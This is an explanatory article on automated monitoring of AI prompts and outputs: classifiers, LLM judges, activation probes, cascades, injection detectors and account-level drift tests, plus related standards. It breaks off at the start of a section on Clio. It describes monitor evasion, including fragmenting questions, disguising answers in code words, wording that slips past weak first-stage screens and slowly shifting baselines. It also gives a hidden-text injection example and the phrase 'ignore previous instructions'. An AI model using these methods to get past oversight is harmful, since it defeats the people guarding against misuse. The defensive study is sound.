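# Automated monitoring of AI inputs and outputs for misuse and security incidents

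## What is monitored, by whom and for what

Automated monitoring of AI inputs and outputs uses software to check the text people send to an AI model, and the text the model sends back, for signs that somebody is abusing or attacking the model. The software, called a monitor, scores each piece of text and flags it when the score passes a set threshold. Many monitors are classifiers, which are machine-learning models that learn from examples to sort harmful text from harmless. According to BlueDot Impact, an organisation that teaches AI safety, monitoring usually pairs a classifier that checks the user's prompt for attempts at misuse with another that catches unsafe text in the response before the user sees it.

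Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to produce what its safeguards should block. Clifford writes in *Preventing AI Misuse*, an overview from the GPT-4 period, that OpenAI put six months of safety work into GPT-4 and users jailbroke it within 24 hours of release. Monitoring is a second line of defence for when a model complies with a request it should refuse.

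Monitoring only works if someone other than the user controls the computer the model runs on. Clifford points out that people who download an open model can often disable its filters by changing a few lines of code. So monitoring covers models that people use through a company's servers, but not models they download and run at home.

### One request, from prompt to payment

Suppose an office worker asks an AI agent (a model that can use tools as well as write text) to go through the week's supplier emails and pay whatever is due.

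Suppose a worker asks an AI agent to pay the invoices in a mailbox. A monitor can read this prompt before the model does, but the prompt is harmless. The agent then proposes a search of the mailbox, and a monitor can read that proposal before the search runs. The search returns forty emails, one of which contains white text on a white background telling any AI assistant that the supplier's bank details have changed. A monitor might catch this text if it reads the fetched emails, but not if it reads only the worker's prompt. Next the agent proposes a payment to the new account, which is the last point at which anyone can stop the money. The agent's final response, that all invoices have been paid, looks as harmless as the prompt.

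Microsoft builds these reading points into Foundry, its platform for running models and agents, and calls them user input, tool call, tool response and output. The two tool points apply only to agents, and Microsoft still labels them a preview. Whether they are scanned also depends on the customer's setup, because an agent's own filters completely replace those on its underlying model. In Microsoft's example, a customer gives an agent a violence filter on prompts and final outputs only, so nothing that passes between the agent and its tools is scanned. With the same gap in the invoice case, the monitor would scan the polite request and the polite summary but miss the theft that happened between them.

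In principle, monitoring can also cover the reasoning that some models write out before they act, and the models' internal activations. OWASP's *Input threats*, part of a security guide from a non-profit that advises software developers, recommends comparing an agent's stated plan with what it then does, but warns that the stated reasoning is itself an output and is not guaranteed to record the model's internal computation. An operator with access to the model's internals can attach an activation probe, a very small classifier that reads the activations instead of the text.

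### Four threats

It matters a good deal who is attacking whom, because the evidence turns up in different places.

In plain misuse, the user is the adversary. They may want help with a phishing campaign or a weapon, and the evidence is in the prompt and the response, though it is often disguised. BlueDot Impact lists some common disguises: switching languages, framing the request as a script for a play, and replacing revealing words with innocent ones.

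Prompt injection is the attack in the invoice story. A third party hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the user is a victim. The evidence lies in the fetched material and in the agent's next action. (OWASP uses the term more widely, and includes instructions that an attacker types straight into the prompt.)

The text of prompts and outputs may not show that an account has been stolen, because the thief could ask the model anything. The thief has somebody's password or API key, the string of characters that lets a program use the model at the key owner's expense. The signs of theft are in the account's activity, such as a login from a new country or ten times the usual volume overnight.

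Copying is unusual among the four because a monitor can detect it only from the number and pattern of questions. A competitor sends a model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. This technique is called distillation, and it is illicit when the provider's terms forbid it. Each question may be harmless on its own, such as one about Python or chemistry homework. OWASP therefore recommends limiting how often each account can query a model, plus an overall cap, since a determined copier will spread the work over many accounts.

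A monitor that scores one exchange at a time can detect some misuse and prompt injection, but it sees very little evidence of stolen accounts or copying. Detecting those requires somebody to look across conversations. Attackers also combine these methods, for instance by using a stolen account to commit misuse under another person's name.

### Two kinds of operator

The provider runs the model and sells access to it. The deploying organisation puts the model into its own product, as a bank does with a customer-service chatbot, or gives it to its staff. EN 304 223, the AI security standard published in December 2025 by the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, makes nearly the same distinction between "Developers", who create or adapt a model, and "System Operators", who embed it in their infrastructure. A company that does both belongs to both categories.

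The provider sees traffic from all its customers, so it can notice the same jailbreak in fifty accounts. But if one of those customers is a bank, the provider may not know who the bank's users are, or whether a question about toxins comes from a toxicologist. The bank knows its users and which payments are normal, and it can match the chatbot's logs against its mail and payment records, but it can't see other customers' traffic and usually can't see inside the model. Microsoft sells tools for both positions. Its content filters and abuse detection work where the model runs, and a separate product, Purview, lets a customer audit its own prompts and responses.

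Developers, hosts and providers each have only partial information, according to earlier work cited in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). The report, written for NIST, the US standards agency, draws on three workshops and 87 papers. It also describes legal obstacles to sharing this information. Activity logs may contain personal data, and a provider's privacy promises to business customers may forbid passing anything on. Some customers buy zero data retention, an arrangement under which the provider does not store their prompts and responses. Only the customer can then search those conversations later, if it kept them. The report also notes that employers cannot see the work questions that employees ask through their personal AI accounts.

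### During the answer or afterwards

A monitor can screen an exchange while the model is answering, or it can go through stored conversations later, which is called offline monitoring. Screening during the answer can prevent the harm, but it has to be quick and has to judge an unfinished conversation. Offline monitoring can take hours, compare thousands of accounts and read each conversation to its end, but it can't undo harm that has already happened. In the invoice case, it would show the company where its money went only after the money was gone. But if a copying campaign runs for two months, discovering it in the first week still protects most of what the copier wanted.

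OWASP similarly argues that immediate blocking can reduce the damage to zero if the detection is confident enough, and that slower responses are most useful when an attack unfolds over time. It presents this as guidance on how the controls ought to work, not as a measurement.

A flag does nothing by itself. What follows depends on how sure the monitor is and how bad the suspected harm would be:

- The system may only make a note. Microsoft calls this "annotate" and offers it for models but not for agents, where a flag always blocks.
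- It may refuse the request or cut the answer off.
- It may use a fallback, sending the request to a less capable model, so that an innocent user still gets some answer.
- It may slow the account down or take away an agent's risky tools.
- A person may review the conversation.
- The provider may warn the user, restrict access for a while or ban the account, the sequence Clifford describes for users who keep hitting the filters.
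- The operator may report the case to authorities. US law, for example, obliges online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material once they know of it.

The response has to fit the threat. A ban is reasonable for a persistent misuser, but it makes no sense for a victim of prompt injection and further harms the owner of a stolen account, who needs a new key instead. A compromised agent can also keep acting while investigators are still sorting their alerts. OWASP wants operators to be able to stop it by revoking its credentials or isolating its session, without depending on the agent to cooperate.

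### Four measures

How good is a given monitor? Take 10,000 requests, of which 100 are truly harmful, and suppose a monitor sorts them like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 99 | 189 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,801 | 9,811 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

In an example with 10,000 cases, 100 are harmful, and the monitor flags 90 of those and 99 of the 9,900 harmless cases. The base rate is the share of all cases that are harmful, here 1%. Recall is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags, here 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 1%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, here 90 out of 189, or about 48%.

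People often confuse the false-positive rate with precision. This monitor wrongly flags only one in a hundred harmless requests, yet more than half of its flags are wrong because harmless requests far outnumber harmful ones. When harmful requests are rarer still, precision falls further. Lowering the threshold would catch some of the ten missed cases but cause more false alarms.

Filling in the table's row of unflagged requests requires knowing which 10 of those 9,811 were harmful. In a test, the researchers know because they chose the examples. On live traffic, nobody knows unless people go back and read a sample. Rao and colleagues quote a paper that describes correct labels after deployment as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". An operator can work out a monitor's precision by reviewing its flags, but recall, which shows how much the monitor misses, is much harder to measure.

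### What standards require

Some standards now call for monitoring, and one of the most specific comes from HITRUST, an American body that certifies information security and has many customers in health care. Its AI Security Certification is open to organisations that provide AI products or platforms, but not to those that only use someone else's chatbot. It has up to 44 requirements, including one on monitoring that applies in every AI security assessment. The organisation must monitor the model's inputs and outputs "on at least a monthly basis" for "anomalies indicative of attacks or compromise", and make sure that filters and other guardrails are working.

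This rule requires offline monitoring at least once a month, which is rather slow. A company that checks its logs on the first of each month can meet the requirement and still find out on June 1 about an attack that began on May 2. Separate requirements cover filters that block in real time.

A HITRUST certificate is decent evidence that an organisation performs monitoring, but weak evidence that the monitoring helps. Assessors look for a policy and a procedure, evidence that the organisation has implemented the requirement, measurements, and a process for dealing with problems. The suggested test of implementation is to review the system and confirm that the monthly monitoring takes place. The suggested test of measurement is whether "measures indicate if the organization performs monitoring". An organisation could provide more informative figures, since the general instructions mention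 measuring "operation and/or performance", but it doesn't have to. The requirement sets no minimum recall or limit on false alarms, and does not require evidence that monitoring has ever stopped or shortened an incident. The suggested checks for the neighbouring requirement on logging include whether the organisation has reviewed how effective its controls are, but those for monitoring do not.

The wording appears to be current. HITRUST (2026) released version 11.8.0 of its framework in May, and the announcement mentions no change to AI monitoring. It describes merged requirements, new reference sources and two amended rules, on transporting media and on vetting third parties. HITRUST also publishes the requirement in the same words on a separate page, and classes it as a "detective" control, meaning one that finds problems rather than preventing them. In July 2026, HITRUST reported on feedback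 about proposed updates to its core security assessments, including feedback on "effective monitoring", so related rules may still change.

Under the European standard, ETSI EN 304 223, System Operators "shall" log system and user actions. They "should" analyse those logs for anomalies and security breaches, and "should" monitor a model's internal states where that would help. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), a voluntary code on which the standard builds, defines "shall" as a requirement and "should" as a recommendation. An operator can therefore meet the mandatory part of the monitoring principle by keeping logs without analysing them. According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026), the UK code will change to match the European text.

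NIST's report contains no requirements, but it helps explain why existing requirements are so thin. Rao and colleagues found wide agreement that operators should monitor AI systems after release, but they describe the best practices, validated methods and even shared vocabulary for doing so as nascent. Without an agreed way to measure recall, it is hard to write a rule requiring a specific level, such as 95%. They also list minimal tracking of terms-of-service violations as a gap. One workshop participant said that many organisations were not monitoring for people who adapt models to generate child sexual abuse material, though no count supports that impression.

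## How a single prompt or response is screened

Operators can choose among detectors that need different amounts of computation. Those that need the least match text or files against a fixed list, and those that need the most have a second language model read an exchange and reason about it. Large providers now combine several, so that most traffic is checked only by detectors that need little computation.

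### Fixed rules and statistical filters

A fixed rule compares its input with a list written in advance. The list may hold forbidden words, patterns such as the sixteen digits of a credit card number, or hashes of known files (a hash is a short string that a program computes from a file). Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reports in *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) that it computes a hash of each image users upload to its own products and compares it with databases of hashes from known child sexual abuse images. The lookup needs almost no computing, and a match is strong evidence, but a new image that isn't yet in the databases produces no match.

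Word lists give much weaker evidence. A filter that blocks "exploit" will stop a student's essay on exploited mill workers but let through a request in Welsh for attack code. Rules don't account for context, so they work best when the prohibited content always looks the same.

Statistical filters measure some property of the text without regard to its meaning. A common choice is perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model. A small model estimates the probability pₜ of each token (a word or piece of a word) given the tokens before it, and the filter computes, over n tokens,

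perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · Σ log pₜ)

Ordinary English has low perplexity because a language model predicts it fairly well. Some automated attacks add gibberish that a program has optimised to break a model's refusals, and this gibberish has very high perplexity. A list of part numbers pasted from a spreadsheet does too, so a perplexity filter would wrongly flag it. An attacker who hides a request in a well-written play gets a low score, so the filter is little use against most of the disguises that people type themselves.

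### Classifiers trained on examples

An operator can train a classifier to catch requests by their meaning, usually by adjusting a language model until its scores match the labels on thousands of examples. These examples are hard to get because few people have a large collection of real requests for help with chemical weapons, and no collection includes jailbreaks that haven't been invented yet.

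*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic gets round this by having language models write the examples. The process starts from a constitution, a written list of allowed and forbidden content. For chemical weapons, the forbidden content includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals and scaling up their production, while the allowed content includes listing common medications and explaining high-school chemistry. Without the allowed content, the classifier would tend to block harmless chemistry too.

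These lists can get quite detailed. For Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups:

- Prohibited uses include ransomware and other malware.
- High-risk dual use includes penetration testing, in which a company hires people to break into its own systems. Anthropic wants the classifiers to block this too, because the difference between a tester and a burglar is who gave permission, and Anthropic doesn't yet have good enough controls to limit access to people it knows to be legitimate.
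- Low-risk dual use includes scanning systems that are open to the public.
- Benign uses include debugging, installing patches, and taking malware apart to see how it works.

The developers then use a helpful-only model, a language model without the usual training to refuse, to write requests that cover every category in the constitution, followed by harmful and harmless responses to them. Another model removes any refusals. Software then produces more examples by translating them, paraphrasing them, varying the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model), wrapping them in known jailbreaks, or combining these methods. A model given descriptions of known jailbreaking techniques also generates new attacks, some of which unfold over several turns. The developers add a large pool of harmless text from contractors to limit false alarms.

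The original system has one classifier for inputs and one for outputs. The input classifier receives the entire prompt inside a template that describes the task, and its next-token prediction is the verdict. Its training data includes some prompts that contain nothing dangerous but set up a code, such as "from now on, use fruit names for the chemicals". Once the user and the model share such a code, a monitor that reads only the responses can't interpret them.

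Screening outputs is harder because users expect to see a response while the model is still writing it. If the classifier ran only at the end, the user would already have read everything, so it produces a new score at every token, estimating from the text so far whether the full response will turn out to be harmful. When a score passes the threshold, the system has to stop the response immediately. During Anthropic's bug-bounty programme, an error in the software around the classifier let up to 128 more tokens reach the user after a flag.

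Each training example has a single label for the entire response. The simplest method pushes the score at every token towards that label, but Sharma and colleagues gradually replace the current score with the highest score so far:

pₜ = (1 − ω) · σ(zₜ) + ω · max(σ(z₁), …, σ(zₜ))

Here zₜ is the logit, the classifier's raw output at token t, and σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The weight ω starts at 0 and reaches 1 three-quarters of the way through training. The maximum matches live use, where one high score ends the response. Training on the maximum from the start can be unstable, because only the highest-scoring token then affects what the classifier learns.

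To set the thresholds, the team tried many pairs, one threshold for prompts and one for responses, and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks while false positives stayed under fixed limits. Under one limit, false positives could rise by at most half a percentage point on longer chats from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

A provider can also deliberately block requests that are probably harmless so that it misses fewer harmful ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* describes this as a safety margin, which the company made much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

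To change what such a classifier blocks, the developers repeat the process. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a block that redirected almost all biology questions to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how this was changed. Over several weeks, staff rewrote the constitution to add detailed exemptions for harmless uses, asked experts for comments, produced new training data, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally caught dangerous requests.

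Anthropic runs several classifiers at once, each for one type of harm. If one detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, the system can add instructions to Claude's system prompt to make the response safer.

Screening takes extra computation because the classifiers are themselves language models. In the 2025 design that Sharma and colleagues proposed for practical use, the classifiers increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

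### Reading both sides together

When separate classifiers screen prompts and responses, neither processes the whole exchange. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that exploit this. In a reconstruction attack, the user splits a forbidden question into fragments, scatters them through harmless material such as a computer program, and asks the model to assemble the question and answer it. The prompt then looks like code to the input classifier. In an output obfuscation attack, the user gets the model to disguise its answer, for example by referring to chemical reagents as food flavourings. The response then looks like a strange recipe to the output classifier, which doesn't have the prompt.

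Their successor system uses an exchange classifier, which reads the response together with the prompt. It scores the prompt first, then the response in batches of tokens as the model writes it. The food-flavouring trick is easier to catch when the classifier also has the message that set it up. Scattered questions also tend to become detectable once the model starts reassembling them, because the result often resembles a cipher.

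The exchange classifier needed no special training. The team simply gave their ordinary input classifier the whole exchange. Because a larger model now read all of the output, the exchange classifier used about 50% more compute than the pair of classifiers it replaced. The team then saved many times that extra compute by using activation probes and cascades.

### A language model with a written policy

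Retraining takes time, and a new kind of abuse may have no examples to train on. An alternative is to give a general language model the written policy and the text, and ask whether the text breaks the policy. In the simplest version, a program adds the user's text to a fixed detection prompt and extracts the verdict from the model's reply. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) use this method as one of their monitors at Google DeepMind.

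OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two downloadable models for screening content. Each takes a policy and some content, and produces a verdict along with its reasoning. For example, a video game forum might write a policy against posts that discuss cheating, only to find that the model flags every player who complains about cheaters. The moderators could read the reasoning, add a sentence to the policy allowing complaints, and have a working filter the same morning.

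An ordinary trained classifier learns what harmful examples have in common without being given the policy itself, so it has to be retrained when the policy changes. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* notes that some ready-made safety models, such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, also come with fixed definitions of unsafe content. OpenAI trained its internal model, Safety Reasoner, by having it apply policies to content and rewarding it when its judgments matched those of human experts.

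This flexibility takes a lot of computing, because the judge has to write out its reasoning for each case. In some of OpenAI's launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of all the computing. Writing out the reasoning is also slow, so OpenAI sometimes lets the response go ahead while the judge is still working, and steps in if the judge finds a violation.

OpenAI has found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can be more accurate than a language model judge, especially on complex risks. A judge therefore makes most sense when the harm is new, examples are few or the policy keeps changing. Because the judge is a language model that reads the attacker's text, the attacker can try to jailbreak it too. Anthropic acknowledges the same problem with its classifiers.

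### Activation probes

Rules, text classifiers and judges all start from the text. A probe starts from numbers that the monitored model has already computed. When a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, the activations, and passes them to the next layer. A linear probe takes the list for token t, hₜ, multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results along with a constant b, and turns the total into a score:

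sₜ = σ(w·hₜ + b)

In a toy model with only three activations, if hₜ = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (1.5, 0.5, −1) and b = −1, the total is 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 − 1 = 1, and the score is σ(1), or about 0.73. Real models have thousands of activations in each layer. The probe in Constitutional Classifiers++ joins the activations from all the layers into one very long list, because the probe performed worse with fewer layers.

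The probe adds little computation because the model already has to compute hₜ to write its response. The probe then needs only one multiplication and one addition for each number in hₜ. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues give the example of a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each, where the probe needs 2 × 46 × 4,096 operations per token, or about 377,000. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters has to process the text from scratch, which takes around 8 billion operations per token, about 20,000 times as many.

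Probes also save time. A probe can score a response while the model is producing it, whereas a separate classifier runs at least one step behind, according to Cunningham, Peng and colleagues in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*.

A single odd token can produce a high score by accident, so the system smooths the scores before it compares them with the threshold. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues use an exponential moving average:

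eₜ = α · sₜ + (1 − α) · eₜ₋₁

The running average of the probe's scores starts at e₀ = 0 and uses α = 0.5, so each new score counts for half and the previous average for the other half. Suppose the threshold is 0.6. If the scores are 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, the average peaks at 0.49 and the probe doesn't raise a flag. If they are 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, the average reaches 0.69 and it does. The system only needs to store the current average between tokens.

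Averaging over the whole text can hide a short harmful passage, because twenty harmful tokens in a document of 20,000 would shift the average by a thousandth at most. Long documents are a known weakness of probes, and Kramár and colleagues designed some that keep the highest-scoring tokens instead of averaging over all tokens. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) use a small recurrent network that carries a memory of earlier messages, and they treat the plain linear probe as the special case with no memory.

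Training a probe for live use takes some care, because it has to score every token and the labels cover entire exchanges. Imagine two conversations that open with the same 200 words about fermentation, after which one of them turns to something forbidden. Ordinary training would push the scores for the shared opening towards 0.5, since half of the examples that contain it have the label "harmful". But the opening itself is harmless, and a probe that scored it at 0.5 would be halfway to an alarm before anything had happened. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues deal with this by giving each token's error a weight:

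weightₜ = exp(mₜ/τ) / Σ exp(mᵢ/τ)

Here mₜ is the average logit over the last 16 tokens, the sum runs over every position the probe scores in the exchange, and τ (set to 1 in the paper) controls how sharply the weights differ. Tokens that look harmless get much less weight than tokens that look harmful. The probe can therefore give the fermentation talk a low score with almost no penalty, even in the conversation that later turns harmful. In a harmless conversation, a confident false alarm gets most of the weight, so training sharply lowers its score. A live system needs this because one false alarm cuts off the rest of the response.

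Each probe works with only one model. According to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each model. Probes can also flag a harmless request because of its subject. The probe in Constitutional Classifiers++ flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did.

It is less clear how easily an attacker can fool a probe. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* argues that it is hard, because people can write prompts that manipulate the model's final output but have much less control over its activations. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, however, warned that probes might do worse under direct attack, partly because they are built into the model the attacker is targeting. Anthropic's later attack tests don't settle the matter, because the attackers faced a probe and a text classifier together.

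### Cascades

In a cascade, a monitor that uses little compute screens everything and passes only the suspicious cases to a more accurate monitor that uses more. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because they lead to a second check rather than a refusal.

The first stage of a cascade has to use very little compute because it screens all the traffic. In the first cascade that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues built, this stage was a text classifier about a third the size of the second-stage one, and it passed on roughly 10% of exchanges. If the second stage uses 1 unit of compute per exchange it screens, the first uses 0.33 and the second adds an average of 0.1 across all exchanges, so the first stage accounted for about 77% of the compute. In the final system, a linear probe does the first screening. This system uses 3.5% as much compute as the original pair of classifiers,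 and Anthropic puts it at roughly 1% of the compute needed to run the model.

A home brewer asks how to grow enough yeast from one packet to ferment 200 litres of beer. The steps below show how such a system would screen this harmless request. The weights in step 4 come from Anthropic's design, but the scores and thresholds are invented.

1. The probe scores each token as the model reads the question and starts to answer. Growing microbes in bulk is close to what a biology probe learns to flag, and the smoothed score climbs to 0.60.
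2. The threshold for a second look is 0.20, so the system sends the exchange to the text classifier.
3. The classifier reads the question and the response so far, which is all about malt sugar and clean buckets, and gives a score of 0.02.
4. The system turns both scores back into logits, 0.41 and −3.89, and takes a weighted sum: 0.55 × 0.41 + 0.45 × (−3.89) = −1.53. As a score, that is 0.18.
5. The threshold for blocking is 0.50. The brewer gets an answer and never finds out that anything happened.

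If the probe had made the decision alone with the same blocking threshold, the system would have refused to talk about beer. Other requests would take different routes:

| Request | Probe | Text classifier | Combined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train times to Lisbon | 0.01 | does not run | none | answered |
| Yeast for 200 litres of beer | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.18 | answered |
| Openly forbidden request | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.94 | blocked |
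| Forbidden request in a good disguise | 0.10 | does not run | none | answered |

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues point out that if an attacker finds wording that the weak first stage scores as safe, the strong second stage never checks it. The disguised request then gets through even though the text classifier might have caught it. The obvious remedy is to set a low threshold for the first stage. For their first cascade, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues chose a threshold at which the first stage flagged the vast majority of examples from Anthropic's own attack tests.

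Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds on the probe's score. The system allows requests that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends only those in between to a language model. This avoids some expensive language model calls, but the probe can flag a harmless request without a second check that could overrule it.

The first stage of OpenAI's cascade for GPT-5.6 is a topic classifier, which checks only whether the text is about biology and chemistry or about cybersecurity. Anything on those topics goes to a safety reasoner, which matches the response to a category in a list of threats and blocks it if it is high-risk. The reasoner therefore reviews questions about storing vaccines as well as questions about toxins. This must take more compute than a first stage that looks for signs of harm, but an attacker presumably has to hide the subject as well as the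 harmful intent.

On the two larger GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI also uses activation classifiers for higher-risk uses. When one of them fires, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check runs, then either resumes or blocks the response. This helps because text can't be taken back once a user has read it, but it also causes occasional pauses for innocent users. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes monitors for the later GPT-6 Astra that take in more context for high-risk users. It also describes further classifiers that check the model's reasoning and actions and can stop it from taking unauthorised actions.

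### Instructions where only data should be

Detectors for prompt injection can use the same methods as misuse monitors. A misuse monitor scores how harmful the content is, while an injection detector looks for instructions in content that an agent should treat as data, such as web pages, emails and files. An instruction like "forward this message to the accounts team" may be harmless in itself, but it is a problem when it appears there, because an agent should take its instructions from its developer and user.

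So the detector needs to know where each piece of text came from. The software around the agent has to keep track of this and hand the fetched material to the detector, ideally before the agent reads it. Then there are several ways to proceed:

- A fixed rule can look for crude signs, such as text in the same colour as its background or the phrase "ignore previous instructions".
- A trained classifier can learn from pairs of documents, one ordinary and the other identical except for a planted command.
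- A language-model judge can read the user's request and the fetched page together, and report whether the page contains text that tries to direct an AI system.
- A program can run a small experiment. It tells a spare model to repeat a random code word and ignore whatever follows, then adds the fetched text. If the code word doesn't come back, something in the text has probably taken over.

Instructions aimed at an AI agent are hard to detect because ordinary data is also full of instructions. Recipes include steps such as preheating the oven, software manuals list commands to run, and much office email consists of requests. A detector that flagged every instruction would make an email assistant useless. A useful detector has to separate text meant for a human reader from text aimed at the agent, which attackers can disguise as ordinary writing for people.

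In the invoice case, white text on a white background that addresses "any AI assistant" is fairly easy to detect. But the attacker could instead send a polite letter in the supplier's name, with new bank details and a request for prompt payment. The letter would contain nothing that an injection detector ought to flag, and it might well fool a human clerk.

A monitor can check the agent's next action without finding the instruction that led to it. A payment to an account that the company has never used before warrants review, whatever led the agent to propose it. But the monitor can't tell from this one conversation that the account is new, so it also needs the record of earlier payments.

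## How patterns across conversations and accounts are found

The payment in the invoice case looks suspicious only when compared with earlier payments, and much misuse can likewise be recognized only alongside other activity. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker rewords one forbidden request hundreds of times until some version gets through. Each attempt looks only slightly odd by itself, but three hundred in an hour are plainly an attack. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* uses this example to explain why some attacks show up only across many requests. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports an example from OpenAI, in which conversations that each look like ordinary research together look like an attempted cyberattack.

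To catch patterns across conversations and accounts, an operator has to keep some record of each account's past activity. A public dispute began in 2026 over how much of this record to keep and who should hold it.

### What is normal for an account

An account's baseline is a statistical description of its usual behaviour: how many requests it sends, at what hours, from which places, on what topics and with which tools. For anything the monitor can count, the simplest score is

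z = (x − μ)/σ

where x is today's figure, μ is the account's average and σ is its standard deviation, a measure of how much the figure usually varies. Suppose a bookkeeping firm sends 200 requests a day on average, with a standard deviation of 40. A day with 260 requests scores 1.5, which is nothing much. A day with 500 scores 7.5, and somebody should probably look.

Countries and tools are categories, so the monitor scores them by rarity, as −log₂ p, where p is the estimated probability of that country or tool given the account's history. A country that appears in half of the account's logins scores 1, and one that appears in one login in 1,024 scores 10. A country that has never appeared would score infinity, so the monitor has to reserve a small probability for new countries and tools. It scores topics the same way once a classifier has sorted the requests by topic.

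Adding these scores together gives a single ranking of accounts, but it can count one innocent event several times. If the bookkeepers open an office in Singapore, for example, their locations, hours and languages all change at once. New accounts have no history, so the monitor can only compare them with similar accounts. A baseline helps to find changes in behavior, so it can miss an account that a criminal has misused from the first day.

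An attacker can also shift the baseline by increasing usage gradually. Suppose the monitor compares each day's volume with the previous 30 days, and a thief with a stolen key raises the volume by 2% a day. After 100 days the account is sending about seven times as much as at the start. But each day's volume is only about two standard deviations above the average of the previous 30 days, so a rule with a threshold of three standard deviations never triggers an alert.

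### Adding up small departures

Factories have used the cumulative-sum test since the 1950s to notice that a machine is slowly going out of adjustment. It adds up departures that are too small to matter one at a time:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

Here xₜ is the departure on day t, for instance the z-score, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The sum starts at 0, and the monitor raises an alarm when it reaches a limit, h. With k = 0.5 and h = 4, eight days might go like this (the scores are invented):

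| Day | xₜ | Sₜ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| 7 | 0.9 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 1.7 | 4.7 (alarm) |

The sum passes the limit on day 8, although no single day scores as high as 2. Without the floor at zero, a long quiet spell would push the sum far below zero, and an attacker could then misbehave for weeks before it climbed back. Raising the limit h reduces false alarms but delays true ones. Once the climb has gone on for a month, the patient thief scores about 2 every day, which adds 1.5 to the sum each day and sets off the alarm on the third day.

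### When a classifier stops fitting its traffic

Operators can use the same test to check a monitor instead of an account. Over time, users and attackers start sending requests that a safety classifier's training examples didn't cover. Tracking how often the classifier blocks something won't reveal the new kinds of harmful requests it misses, because it counts them as safe.

In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) look for a classifier's wrong verdicts without labeled live traffic. They attach activation probes to the classifier, not to the model it protects. They use separate probes for "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts because a wrong "safe" verdict misses something harmful, while a wrong "unsafe" verdict blocks something harmless. Each probe estimates the probability that the verdict agrees with the operator's written policy, and the system reverses the verdict if the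 estimate is below one half.

To detect drift, the system counts how often the estimates fall below 0.5 and below 0.95, separately for each kind of verdict, and runs a cumulative-sum test on each of the four counts. Instead of xₜ − k, the test adds a log-likelihood ratio, which measures how much better an observation fits a raised rate than the usual one. Suppose that 10% of estimates usually fall below 0.95 and the test is set to detect a rise to 15% (these figures are also invented). Each estimate below 0.95 then adds ln(0.15/0.10), or 0.41, and each of the others subtracts 0.06, so the sum tends to climb if the rate has risen to 15% and to fall toward zero if it is still 10%.

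Their detection experiment used Llama-Guard-3, a downloadable safety classifier, on recorded exchanges. They mixed in one category of harm that the probes had never trained on, such as fraud or disinformation, and raised its share steadily from zero to 30% over 19,000 exchanges. Across ten categories with ten runs each, the alarm went off in all 100 runs, typically when the new category reached 11.5% of incoming exchanges. By then, about 7,300 exchanges had arrived since the rise began, roughly 400 of them from the new category. So the method can detect a trend in a busy service but is unlikely to catch a single attacker who sends forty prompts.

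It also raised false alarms in 14 of 90 runs on clean traffic. A simpler monitor, which compares the spread of the classifier's recent scores with the old spread, also caught all 100 campaigns. It caught them slightly later, at 13.4%, but raised no false alarms, so the new test isn't clearly a better detector.

Its supposed advantage is in repair. After an alarm, the operator labels a fresh sample and retrains the probes. With up to 1,200 labels for retraining and another 300 for checking, the system returned to within five percentage points of its earlier recall and false alarm rates in 79 of 100 cases. This result overstates how much retraining helped, because the retrained probe had better recall than the old one in only 44 of those 79.

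Sandoval and Topcu also ran several campaigns in sequence on the same system. After each repair, the system treats the new traffic as normal. In two of five of these sequences, a later campaign set off no alarm, and in one of those two, more than half of the "normal" traffic was by then attack material. Someone who steals slowly can evade a moving baseline in much the same way. The drift was all simulated, and nobody was trying to fool the monitor.

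### Groups instead of transcripts

After a drift alarm, the operator knows that the traffic has changed but not how. Nobody can read a million transcripts to find out, and the users would have something to say about it if anyone tried. In December 2024, Anthropic described a system called Clio that lets analysts study groups of conversations instead. It works roughly like this:

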